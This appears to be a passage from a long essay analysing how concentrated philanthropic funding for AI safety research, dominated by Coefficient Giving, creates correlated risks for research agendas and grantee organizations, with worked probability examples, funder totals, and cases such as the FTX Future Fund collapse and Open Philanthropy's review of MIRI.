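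If many researchers make the same choice, the funder may draw the wrong conclusion from its applications. The call was partly an experiment to measure demand for AI safety funding, but researchers were responding to a list of 21 areas, so the funder can't tell what they would have suggested without it. The funder may take a large number of good proposals in a favourite area as confirmation that the area deserved to be a favourite.

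Peter Favaloro, who took over Open Philanthropy's technical grantmaking in late 2024, wrote that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent technical projects were ready for funding. There may have been very few, or some researchers with unusual ideas may have stopped looking for grants and taken other jobs. Critics in online discussions have complained that people work on agendas they privately doubt because the jobs are in those agendas. These complaints are anecdotal, and nobody seems to have measured how common this is.

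### A community can agree too quickly

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found another way close contact can reduce diversity. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he simulated scientists choosing between an established method with a known success rate and a new method that might be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, so they can learn about the new method only if someone uses it.

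Suppose the new method is better, but its first few trials go badly by chance. If everyone sees those results, everyone may go back to the old method, and nobody will produce the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two colleagues, the bad results spread slowly, and someone is more likely to still be using the new method when it starts to produce better ones. In Zollman's simulations, communities in which all scientists shared their results with each other reached agreement sooner but settled on the worse method more often.

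In a later paper, Zollman compared this with research on stomach ulcers. After a large 1954 study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Scientists revived it in the 1980s, and it turned out to be right for most ulcers. Zollman also found that scientists with strong initial opinions could protect a closely connected community, because they kept testing a method after others had lost faith in it, much as Kitcher's stubborn geologists did with continental drift.

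However, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran this kind of model and found that limited communication helped mainly when the problem was hard, because there were few scientists, little data or only a small difference between the methods. AI safety is probably harder in these ways than most fields, but nobody knows how closely it matches the conditions in the simulations.

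Zollman's model leaves out the effect of a dominant funder. His scientists can keep using an unpopular method for as long as they like, while a grant-funded team usually needs someone else to agree that it should continue. If a disappointing result reaches the team's peers, the funder's advisers and the grantmaker at about the same time, they may all lose confidence shortly before the grant comes up for renewal.

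This also complicates the argument for putting several agendas in one building. Resolution's founders want researchers to exchange ideas every few days, which should help them combine partial results but could also spread a premature judgement. A funder could reduce this risk by guaranteeing some teams' money for several years and letting them share results freely, so that they would hear bad news but wouldn't have to act on it immediately.

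### The slow start

A few people's judgement once held back Open Philanthropy's whole portfolio. In his review of 2024, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical AI safety and was trying to catch up. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed these grants, had moved on to tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would come soon. A search for a senior outside expert failed, and Favaloro took over late in the year. He has also said that a shortage of technical grantmakers limited how much the team could give.

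Berger gave another reason that bears more directly on correlated bets. The organization had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants, so it gave this work a lower priority. The likely returns then improved as language models became capable enough for researchers to test previously theoretical predictions about dangerous behaviour, but the funder was too slow to change its view.

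This resembles Zollman's story about a method that starts poorly, although Open Philanthropy never entirely stopped funding technical work. The judgement was about technical research as a whole, so it could hold back interpretability, oversight and theory at once. A multi-agenda organization that depended on Open Philanthropy would have had little protection, because all its agendas would have been in the category the funder had rated lower.

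Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) credits the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund with supporting some of this work independently before Open Philanthropy's own expansion. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded the fund in 2023. It has only about one full-time employee but has made more than 150 grants, according to Manifund.

A small fund recognized an opportunity that the largest funder was slow to pursue, but it didn't have enough money to fill the gap. Manifund's rough estimates imply that the smaller fund gave about $7 million in total before 2025, while Open Philanthropy gave $46 million to technical safety in 2024 alone. A second funder with independent judgment is much more useful if it also has a large budget.

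Open Philanthropy said that the field's philanthropic funding was concentrated in itself and Good Ventures. It had sometimes wished that other funders would make different bets, and it invited new donors to correct its blind spots. It was also recruiting donors to work with its own advisers, though donors who follow the same advice add funding without making their bets as independent. But it praised the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Longview Philanthropy specifically because they advise donors separately.

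### Has the portfolio become more diverse?

Coefficient Giving's portfolio has changed a great deal since 2024. Its 2025 call covered much more than benchmarks, and its grant to Resolution was a large move towards theory. The institute that Jacob Tsimerman is setting up should bring in mathematicians who haven't spent years absorbing the field's assumptions. Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders through Project Tailwind, which Manifund says offers from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an established organization.

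These changes are substantial, and some address the weaknesses described above. A theorist's proof about how training works may still hold after model designs change. A founder from outside the field may question an assumption that everyone inside it takes for granted.

However, the money may be spreading less widely than the topics. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025, averaging about $1.7 million, and 75 for 2026 up to the start of November, averaging about $3.2 million. These averages are only a rough guide, because the public list omits some large commitments, including $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and may omit many small grants too. But the Resolution grant alone, about a third of which is conditional, is larger than everything the technical team gave in 2025.

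The new bets also share some risks with the old ones. Resolution's automated research, for example, would suffer if it lost access to the strongest models. Project Tailwind comes with a list of initiatives that Coefficient Giving would like to fund, and founders may choose from the list for the same reasons that applicants chose favourite topics in 2025. The portfolio is almost certainly more diverse than it was in 2024, but it is much harder to say how many of its bets are independent.

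### What data would measure the correlation?

Researchers can already study some of the overlap. Manifund's database Trace covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, with more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Anyone can download the grants, according to *Announcing Trace*. A researcher could classify them by agenda, then measure how concentrated each funder's money is or check how often other funders support agendas that Coefficient Giving doesn't. Some entries are estimates, and the coverage of smaller funders is patchy. For example, Trace itemizes only 9% of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated giving.

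A good study would have to weight the grants by size. A portfolio with one grant of $160 million and a hundred grants of $1 million is equivalent to fewer than three equal grants by a standard measure of concentration, which divides 1 by the sum of the squared shares. That figure would understate the portfolio's diversification if the large grant supported several agendas, so the study would also have to look inside multi-agenda organizations.

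But a diverse list of topics doesn't prove that the bets are independent. An interpretability project and a control project may look unrelated in a database and still need the same assumption about future AI. To find that out, a funder could extend the forecasts its staff already make. For each grant, the grantmaker would estimate the chance of success if a particular assumption is true, a, and the chance if it is false, b. If the assumption has probability q, and the grants are otherwise independent, the covariance between grants 1 and 2 is

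q(1 − q)(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂)

In the example with ten agendas, q is 0.5, a is 0.2 and b is 0, which gives a covariance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.11. The second grant might instead fund a theory project with an 8% chance of success if the assumption is true and a 12% chance if it is false. The covariance would then be slightly negative, so the project would partly insure the portfolio against the assumption being false.

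The funder could do this for a few assumptions, such as short timelines, continued access to companies' models, and AI systems that people can still supervise. The estimates would be rough, and grantmakers would leave out any assumption they had all overlooked, so outsiders with different views should help choose the assumptions and make some of the forecasts.

Rejected proposals would also help show where the portfolio narrows. If they covered a much wider range of agendas than the accepted ones, the grantmakers' choices would be narrowing it. If they covered the same range, the narrowing would have happened earlier, when researchers decided what to propose. The funder could investigate that by asking applicants, in a survey its grantmakers couldn't see, what they would work on with five years of unconditional funding. The share who named a different agenda from the one in their proposal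 would show how much the funder's preferences were shaping the field.

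## What happens to a specialized organization when one funder pays for most of it?

Even if the research bets in a portfolio are independent, the organizations making them may all depend on the same funder. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in learning theory, a multi-agenda organization could ask it to pay for work on scalable oversight instead, but a learning theory group would have to find another funder or close.

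### What a second funder is worth

Suppose an organization has one funder and a 10% chance of losing it each year. Its chance of lasting five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Now suppose it has two funders, either of which could sustain it alone, and each independently has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. If the organization always replaces a lost funder before the next year, it closes only if both leave in the same year. The chance of that is 1% each year, so its chance of lasting five years is 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

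The 95% figure holds only if the organization replaces a lost funder before the next year starts. If it never finds a replacement, it lasts five years only if at least one of the original two funders stays throughout, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.59)², or about 83%. A second funder is therefore valuable in large part because it gives the organization time to look for a third.

Having several agendas can also protect an organization, but only against some losses. Suppose six of the ten percentage points come from the funder losing faith in an agenda, and the other four from events such as a fall in the funder's wealth. An organization that can always offer its funder another agenda faces only the 4% annual risk, so it has an 82% chance of lasting five years with a single funder.

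The risk of losing a funder also lowers the chance that the research succeeds. Suppose an agenda needs eight years of work and then has a 10% chance of success. If the organization has a 10% chance each year of losing its only funder, it has only a 43% chance of lasting eight years, which lowers the agenda's chance of success to about 4%. This is as bad as the worst loss of focus considered earlier.

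If ten such organizations lose their funding independently of one another, the chance of at least one success is 36%. If one funder pays for all ten and would drop them all at once, the chance is 28%. A real funder would probably be less fickle, but the comparison shows that sharing a funder makes organizations more likely to fail together, even when their research is unrelated.

### Most of the money still comes from one place

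Manifund's August 2026 bulletin of AI safety funders gives rough totals for the main philanthropic sources.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
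| Six smaller funders | about $30 million | about $60 million |
| Total | about $555 million | about $1.8 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |

Many of these numbers are guesses from public information. Some money appears twice, because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes its own grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure covers only its public grants, so its true share that year may have been higher.

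The expected fall to 56% is even less certain. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund had listed about $240 million of grants for 2026 by early November, or about $470 million with its unlisted commitments to Resolution and Redwood Research. Other grants are probably missing from the list, but the $1 billion estimate still looks high. Coefficient Giving's share would be 39% if it gave $500 million and every other funder gave as much as estimated, or 65% if it gave the full $1 billion and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety.

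### Could another funder take over?

A funder is dominant if most of its grantees could not find another main funder after it left. This test is more useful than the funder's share of the field, which doesn't show how a particular grantee would cope without it.

A small group that gets $800,000 a year from Coefficient Giving has a reasonable chance of passing this test. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could replace all of it with about 2% of what it gave in 2025. Redwood Research would have much more trouble. Stan reported that Redwood ran on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which is slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in total in 2025. The grant may cover several years, but few other funders could make one that large.

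The test is harder to pass when many grantees need replacement funding at once. If Coefficient Giving had withdrawn a tenth of its 2025 funding, the other funders would have had to increase their giving by about a quarter to fill the gap. If it had withdrawn all of it, they would have had to give more than three and a half times as much. An organization may therefore identify a good substitute funder but find that many other grantees are asking the same funder for money.

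### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in early 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September to several causes, including AI safety. Its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees never received the money they were promised, and others later returned money they had already received.

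The collapse also hurt organizations that had never dealt with FTX. While the fund was growing, people left other jobs to start AI safety projects. When it disappeared, funding fell back to roughly its earlier level, but more people were competing for it, so the remaining funders could set a higher standard. Perhaps hundreds of people had made career decisions they would not have made without the fund, though nobody has a reliable count.

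The loss of FTX funding had nothing to do with the quality of the grantees' research. A group close to a major result could lose its funding on the same day as a group with a hopeless idea. Running several agendas would not have protected either group if FTX had been funding every one.

### The withdrawals of 2024

Good Ventures gave its grantees a milder shock in June 2024, when it announced that it would leave some smaller areas within the causes it supported and by default would not enter new causes in the near term. It said that the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. If its giving was close to the $691 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2023, the cuts came to less than about $35 million a year.

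A 5% cut is small for a funder, but it can eliminate all the funding of an organization that works in only one of the abandoned areas.

Good Ventures said that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Its leaders had taken on too much and wanted to concentrate on strategies that they believed in more and had time to engage with. In the public discussion that followed, Dustin Moskovitz said that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer for him than money. People held him responsible for whatever his grants supported, and he didn't want to keep defending projects he doubted.

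The donors made the decision. Open Philanthropy only recommended grants, so a grantee could have had an excellent relationship with its staff and still lost its funding. Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and for his organization's failure to anticipate it. He called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes.

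The announcement didn't fully list the abandoned areas, so other donors and grantees had to piece a list together. Berger mentioned research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which his staff had hoped to explore. People in the field added work on invertebrates and wild animals. In AI safety, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that Good Ventures had also stopped supporting many right-leaning policy groups and several organizations linked to the rationalist community around the website LessWrong. Observers still disagree about how strict some of these exclusions were.

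Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works on many causes, lost support for its projects on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and probably some for its work on digital minds. The Navigation Fund, another funder, agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026, but several other projects still had no secure replacement funding months later. Having several research areas helped the organization as a whole, but one donor's decision still reduced funding for two or three of them at once.

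The same recommender estimated that the excluded AI safety groups could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and he thought they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as promising as others to get funding. These are one person's estimates, but they fit what the replacement test would predict. In that year's round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, gave out more than $19 million, compared with an initial target of $5 million to $15 million, and could still rescue only some of the groups.

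By October 2025, Good Ventures had reopened some of the areas and was again willing to consider research on digital minds and a wider range of right-leaning AI policy work. A specialized organization that had closed during the intervening sixteen months could not benefit, however good its research had been.

### Planning around the funder

Applicants may shape their proposals to suit a funder, and grantees may shape their plans to keep its money. An adviser to major donors recalls strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He sells advice to donors and runs a fund, so he has an interest in persuading them to give through more channels. But after a critic described the mood among grantees and staff, Moskovitz also accepted that his decisions were having a chilling effect he had not intended.

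Asking for a funder's opinion can be sensible, because its staff may have seen similar projects fail. But an organization may drop a better plan because it fears the funder won't renew the grant.

A hypothetical team has a project with a 10% chance of success, and in its second year it finds a stranger approach with a 13% chance. It expects a 90% chance of having its grant renewed if it continues and a 65% chance if it switches. With one funder, switching lowers its overall chance of success from 9% to 8.5%, so the team stays with the weaker idea. With two independent funders, either of which could support it alone, switching raises the overall chance from 9.9% to 11.4%.

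| Number of funders | Keeps the current project | Switches to the stranger approach |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| Two | 9.9% | 11.4% |

A second funder makes it reasonable for the team to pursue its better idea, even though its ideas and commitment to the mission are the same with one funder or two.

Taking money from more funders also has drawbacks. A director who writes reports for eight donors has less time for research, and the donors may want the work to go in different directions. Two or three funders who can each keep the organization running are probably better for it than many small ones.

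### More time to find a replacement

A funder can reduce the damage its departure would cause by making longer grants. Suppose it makes three-year grants and still has a 10% chance each year of losing interest, but acts on this only at renewal. The organization reaches its fifth year if the funder is still interested after three, so its chance of doing so is 73%, compared with 59% under yearly grants. The funder is as likely to lose interest as before, but the organization has longer to prove itself or look for alternatives.

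Coefficient Giving has made very large multi-year commitments outside AI safety. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would provide $4.5 billion over three years for global health programmes that GiveWell recommends. By contrast, project grants under the 2025 call for AI safety research would typically last two years at most. A funder has good reason to avoid a long commitment to an unproven team, but a group with an eight-year agenda may need four or more consecutive grants.

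When a funder leaves, it can make an exit grant, a final payment that covers perhaps another year. If it ended 5% of its funding each year and gave every affected group another year of funding, the exit grants would cost about 5% of its annual budget. Staff could finish their experiments and write up what they had learned.

But a bankrupt funder, such as FTX, can't make exit grants. Reserves give better protection because the organization already has the money, but they might need to be large. Good Ventures took sixteen months to reopen some areas, and an organization that spends $3 million a year would need $4 million in the bank to wait that long. Most donors would rather spend that money on researchers. A funder might also be reluctant to support a group that appears to have plenty of cash.

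Even a loyal donor may plan to stop eventually. Good Ventures is working towards a "spend-down" rate of giving, which would use up its fortune instead of preserving it. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a centre for research on philanthropy, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz were approaching that rate, and that this had allowed Coefficient Giving to do more for other donors. Spending down gives grantees more money in the short run, but those who depend on the couple will eventually need another funder.

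### Why most grantees can't make one funder a minority

According to Open Philanthropy, many of the strongest AI safety grantees want less than half their money to come from any single source. If a group will accept no more from Good Ventures than it raises elsewhere, each $1 from a new donor is implicitly matched, because it lets the group accept about $1 more from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

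It also estimated in 2025 that the grants it recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because of these matches. It was trying to recruit donors when it published the estimate, so the range deserves some caution, though the reasoning is sound.

A match magnifies losses as well as gains. Suppose a group that limits Good Ventures to half of its budget receives $1 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from other donors. If one of those donors withdraws $200,000, the group must also turn down $200,000 from Good Ventures to stay within its limit, so its budget falls by $400,000. In practice it would probably relax the limit, and then it would depend more on Good Ventures just when its other support was weakening.

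Better fundraising also cannot make every organization less dependent on the main funder while the field's total funding stays the same. If one funder supplies 72% of the money, grantees get an average of 72% of their funding from it, weighted by size. An organization that lowers its own share therefore raises the share for others. Small groups have the best chance of diversifying, since a handful of individual donors can cover most of a $500,000 budget but not most of a $20 million one.

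In 2025, funders other than Coefficient Giving gave about $155 million. If every grantee had refused to take more than half its budget from Coefficient Giving, the field could have accepted only $155 million of Coefficient Giving's $400 million. Total funding would have fallen from $555 million to $310 million, and many organizations would have had to shrink or close right away to avoid the risk of having to do so later.

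Under the 2026 estimates, other funders would supply about $790 million, so the same rule would leave only about $210 million of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion unused. The rule could therefore become workable if the new money arrives. Organizations can also seek money from governments, universities or foundations that fund ordinary science. A group that improves software security will find getting such money much easier than one that proves theorems about hypothetical superintelligence.

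### New money, and where it comes from

Longview Philanthropy has grown the fastest. The total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, so it directed about $177 million in six months. That is nearly three times its AI safety giving in all of 2025. At that pace, it could become the main supporter of many mid-sized groups that lost Coefficient Giving's funding. However, Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, so replacing that funding would usually depend on whether its clients agreed.

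The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become larger than either. One of its first three programmes is AI resilience, which includes model safety but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Several of the foundation's biggest recent announcements were about other subjects. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced $50 million for 163 community non-profits. Manifund estimates $250 million for AI safety in 2026, but probably only part of it would reach agendas such as debate or learning theory.

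Anthropic's share sale has created the largest prospect of future donations. The company began trading on 19 November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources for these donations. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company will match them with more shares. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, but these pledges are not legally binding.

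Very little of this has reached anyone. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable for giving. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), and the co-founders may have to wait until November.

Canelakes lists what Anthropic itself has given or promised: $50 million for Bay Area non-profits, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in non-profits, and $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. None of these pays mainly for independent technical safety research. A specialized organization that hired ten people now because it expected Anthropic money would repeat a mistake some people made with FTX, even though Anthropic's shares, unlike FTX's promises, trade on a public market.

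The new donors could reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving but make more of the field dependent on AI companies. By the estimates Canelakes reports for the fund, the employees' pledges and the match, a $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of the commitments by about $1.6 billion, four times what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. AsiaOne reports that he and Tuna have moved their stake into a non-profit. This prevents them from profiting personally but doesn't protect their philanthropy from a fall in the share price.

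Organizations with different donors could also depend on the same opinions if those donors think alike. Some critics expect people who made their fortunes at Anthropic to favour technical research that can proceed alongside the company's own, and to neglect campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. That is plausible, but the donors may disagree with one another more than the critics expect. In *The Flood*, Leicht described prospective donors to AI politics whose views ranged from locking down the most advanced models to releasing them for public scrutiny. He worried more that too few organizations were ready to act on such different views.

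The danger from share prices is easier to estimate. Chen asked how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter said that Claude had estimated 10%, and that they would have guessed higher. An estimate of 10% over two years is roughly 5% a year. Suppose an organization has two funders, each with the usual 10% yearly chance of leaving, but half of that risk comes from an AI crash that would hit both. Even if the organization can replace one lost funder within a year, its chance of lasting five years is 76%, compared with 95% if the two funders' risks were independent.

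Donors can break this link by selling their shares and holding the proceeds in assets that don't depend on AI until they donate them. For now, restrictions on sales prevent many Anthropic employees from doing this. In the meantime, a specialized organization with one funder whose wealth depends on AI would gain more from a second funder whose wealth doesn't. The Navigation Fund, which kept Rethink Priorities' insect work going, relies on Jed McCaleb's cryptocurrency fortune. Cryptocurrency is volatile, but its value won't necessarily fall in the same year as Anthropic's.

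## How can a funder judge an organization with a single bet over several years?

A second funder can protect an organization from one donor's losses, but no funder should keep paying for research that has stopped being promising. For years, though, an agenda with a small chance of a large success looks much like a failing one. In both cases, researchers publish papers, report partial results and give plausible reasons why the main result is taking longer than planned.

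The staff of a single-agenda organization know the agenda best, but they also have the most to lose by giving up on it, because concluding that their central idea is wrong would put them out of work. This can affect the judgment of even honest staff, since someone who has spent four years on a theory can nearly always think of one more thing to try.

### What a milestone can tell the funder

Suppose a funder thinks a new agenda has a 10% chance of being sound, meaning that it would eventually succeed if someone kept paying for it. The team agrees to a milestone for its second year. The funder expects 80% of sound agendas and 40% of doomed ones to meet it. If the team meets the milestone, the chance that its agenda is sound becomes

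(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%

and if the team misses it, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 3.6%

So a team that does exactly what it promised will still probably fail. Meeting three such milestones in a row would raise its chance of success to 47% if each were independent evidence, but at one milestone every two years, that would take six years.

A milestone is informative if sound and doomed agendas meet it at very different rates. The table uses made-up rates to show what the same funder would learn from four milestones.

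| Milestone | Sound agendas that meet it | Doomed agendas that meet it | Chance of being sound if met | Chance of being sound if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish three papers | 95% | 90% | 11% | 5% |
| The two-year milestone above | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| Correctly predict something surprising about trained models | 30% | 3% | 53% | 7% |
| Pass a check that the theory can't do without | 98% | 50% | 18% | 0.4% |

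A funder learns very little from the organization's papers, because competent people can publish plenty about a wrong idea. A surprising prediction that comes true is strong evidence for the agenda, but the lack of one doesn't mean much. A test of something the agenda depends on is most useful when the team fails it. The hardest number to estimate is usually how often a doomed agenda would still meet the milestone, and a team that believes in its agenda has little reason to think about that.

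The funder also has to check whether the team met the milestone. If teams that miss it present the result as a success half the time, the funder hears of success for 90% of sound agendas and 70% of doomed ones. A reported success then raises the chance that the agenda is sound from 10% to only 12.5%.

### Paying in stages

Milestones are more useful if the funder hasn't already committed all the money. Suppose an agenda needs $1 million for its first two years and $4 million after that. A funder with $50 million could promise the full $5 million to each of ten agendas, which would give a 65% chance of at least one success.

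The funder could instead pay the $4 million only to teams that meet the two-year milestone. Since 44% of teams meet it, the average agenda then costs $2.76 million, and $50 million covers about 18 agendas. Each has only an 8% chance of success, because a fifth of the sound ones miss the milestone and lose their funding. But the chance of at least one success rises to 78%, provided the funder can find eight more agendas as good as the first ten.

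A more patient funder could give a second test to every team that misses its first, and stop funding only those that miss both. It would close 33% of the organizations instead of 56%, and lose 4% of the sound agendas instead of 20%. But the second tests would use money that could have started new agendas, and a new agenda is a better bet, with a 10% chance of being sound compared with 3.6% for one that has missed a test.

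For any of this to work, the condition has to concern the research, unlike the hiring and computing conditions on Resolution's grant.

Staged funding might also push researchers towards low-risk projects that they can finish before the review. In the example, staging stops being worthwhile if this pressure cuts the average agenda's chance of being sound from 10% to about 7%.

### Two ways of funding risky science

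In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for this kind of effect among American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints scientists for five years and lets them change direction. It tends to be lenient at the first review, and it phases out its support if it doesn't renew. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health is shorter, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure.

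The three economists compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighting the comparison so that the groups were similar before the HHMI appointments. The HHMI investigators later published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less, for their age, than their author's own least-cited earlier work.

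Tolerance of failure should produce both more hits and more flops. If HHMI had merely picked better scientists, the extra flops would be hard to explain. But HHMI didn't choose people at random, and its support also brought prestige and generous funding, so longer grants may not explain the whole difference. HHMI also appoints people who have already done excellent work. A funder has less reason to be so patient with a new team whose members have never led research.

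The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds early energy technology for the US government, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its programme directors agree technical milestones with each team and check progress every quarter. They can rewrite the milestones, extend the project, cut its budget or end it. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal records to study these decisions. It treats the decisions as a form of risk management, since an agency that can change or stop a project later can take a bigger chance on it at the start.

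Their study describes how the managers behaved but has no randomly chosen group of projects that they left alone, so it can't show how much the intervention helped. ARPA-E's managers also have an advantage over AI safety funders, because a battery team can promise a certain amount of stored energy per kilogram and then measure it. Nobody can yet measure how close a theory of learning is to making superintelligence safe.

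An AI safety funder could talk to a team every quarter, as ARPA-E does, but make funding decisions only every three to five years, as HHMI does. The funder would learn about problems early without making the researchers feel that they were being evaluated in every conversation.

### Open Philanthropy checked its forecasts

Written forecasts stop a funder from quietly changing its account of what it expected. Open Philanthropy's staff began recording numerical predictions in early 2016, according to the organization's *Internal Forecasts*. A grantmaker might write that a grantee has a 30% chance of producing a certain result by the end of next year, then later mark the prediction true or false.

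*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviewed the results across all of the organization's causes. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. They had marked 743 of these true or false. Another 487 were overdue for scoring, often because the grantmaker wouldn't score them until the grant came up for renewal, and staff had left 115 unassessed for reasons such as vague wording.

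Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, so they did somewhat better than chance.

Their probabilities were mostly well calibrated. Of the predictions made with 20% to 30% confidence, 27% came true, and of those made with 80% to 90% confidence, 83% did. Prieto found overconfidence above 90%, but this finding rests on only eight predictions, five of which came true.

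The forecasts' low resolution is more worrying for a funder of single-bet organizations. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and it was 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 0.25. A grantmaker who said 10% for every agenda in a portfolio could be perfectly calibrated and still have no idea which ones to renew. One suggested explanation is that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, without gathering evidence. Better resolution would probably take much more time per forecast, and Prieto wasn't sure the extra time would be worth it.

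The person who wrote a prediction usually also scored it, often after hearing from the grantee what had happened. An ambiguous result could therefore get an unintentionally generous score. The scored predictions also weren't a random sample.

Even perfect forecasts of this kind wouldn't measure impact. In one of Prieto's examples, a grantmaker gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. In another, the prediction was that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work was "very good" after two years. Both predictions could come true even if the research agenda was bound to fail. A forecaster could give every team a 44% chance of meeting the two-year milestone above and have an excellent calibration record without knowing which agendas were sound. Only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead, which is when many research agendas would start to produce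 results.

Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make such forecasts, but it doesn't appear to have published a newer review of their accuracy. In March 2026, it closed its Forecasting Fund, which supported forecasting outside the organization.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. Its researchers were slightly too pessimistic about unlikely events and slightly too optimistic about likely ones. They and their grantees were also often too optimistic about how long things would take. For instance, the researchers predicted how cost-effective a water treatment programme would look by April 2023, but by then they didn't have enough new data to update the estimate. AI safety grantmakers probably make the same mistake about timing, and it is more serious for them because a missed deadline may be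 their main evidence that an agenda is in trouble.

GiveWell now also reviews old grants to estimate how much good they did, and it published the first of these reviews in 2025. One found that a 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which fortifies flour, had been far more cost-effective than expected, and GiveWell then renewed its support with $10 million over two years. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a researcher discusses a programme that turned out twice as cost-effective as predicted and calls estimates at the time of a grant "pretty noisy". If estimates are this noisy for programmes that deliver goods and services somebody can count, a grantmaker's first estimate for a theory of AI alignment deserves very little trust.

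### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The best-documented case of a large funder trying to judge an unusual research agenda involves the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2016 MIRI's main agenda was Agent Foundations, a mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would think and act. One research question was how such a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove.

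Open Philanthropy found this work especially hard to evaluate, so it reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best. Two technical advisers read each of the four results that MIRI had written up, and eight academics wrote outside reviews. One programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Then the staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

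The advisers thought all the reviewed work amounted to about what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, but still gave $500,000 because it thought its own assessment might be wrong, wanted more variety in the field, and credited MIRI with drawing attention to alignment early.

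MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the outside reviews were generally negative. It had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, a bad review was about as likely for a sound agenda as for a doomed one, so the reviews should hardly have changed the funder's mind. That argument could excuse any amount of failure, but there was some evidence for it. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

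Open Philanthropy wrote down what it would need to see in two years: a stronger and more easily judged case for the agenda, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. But it increased its support after one year.

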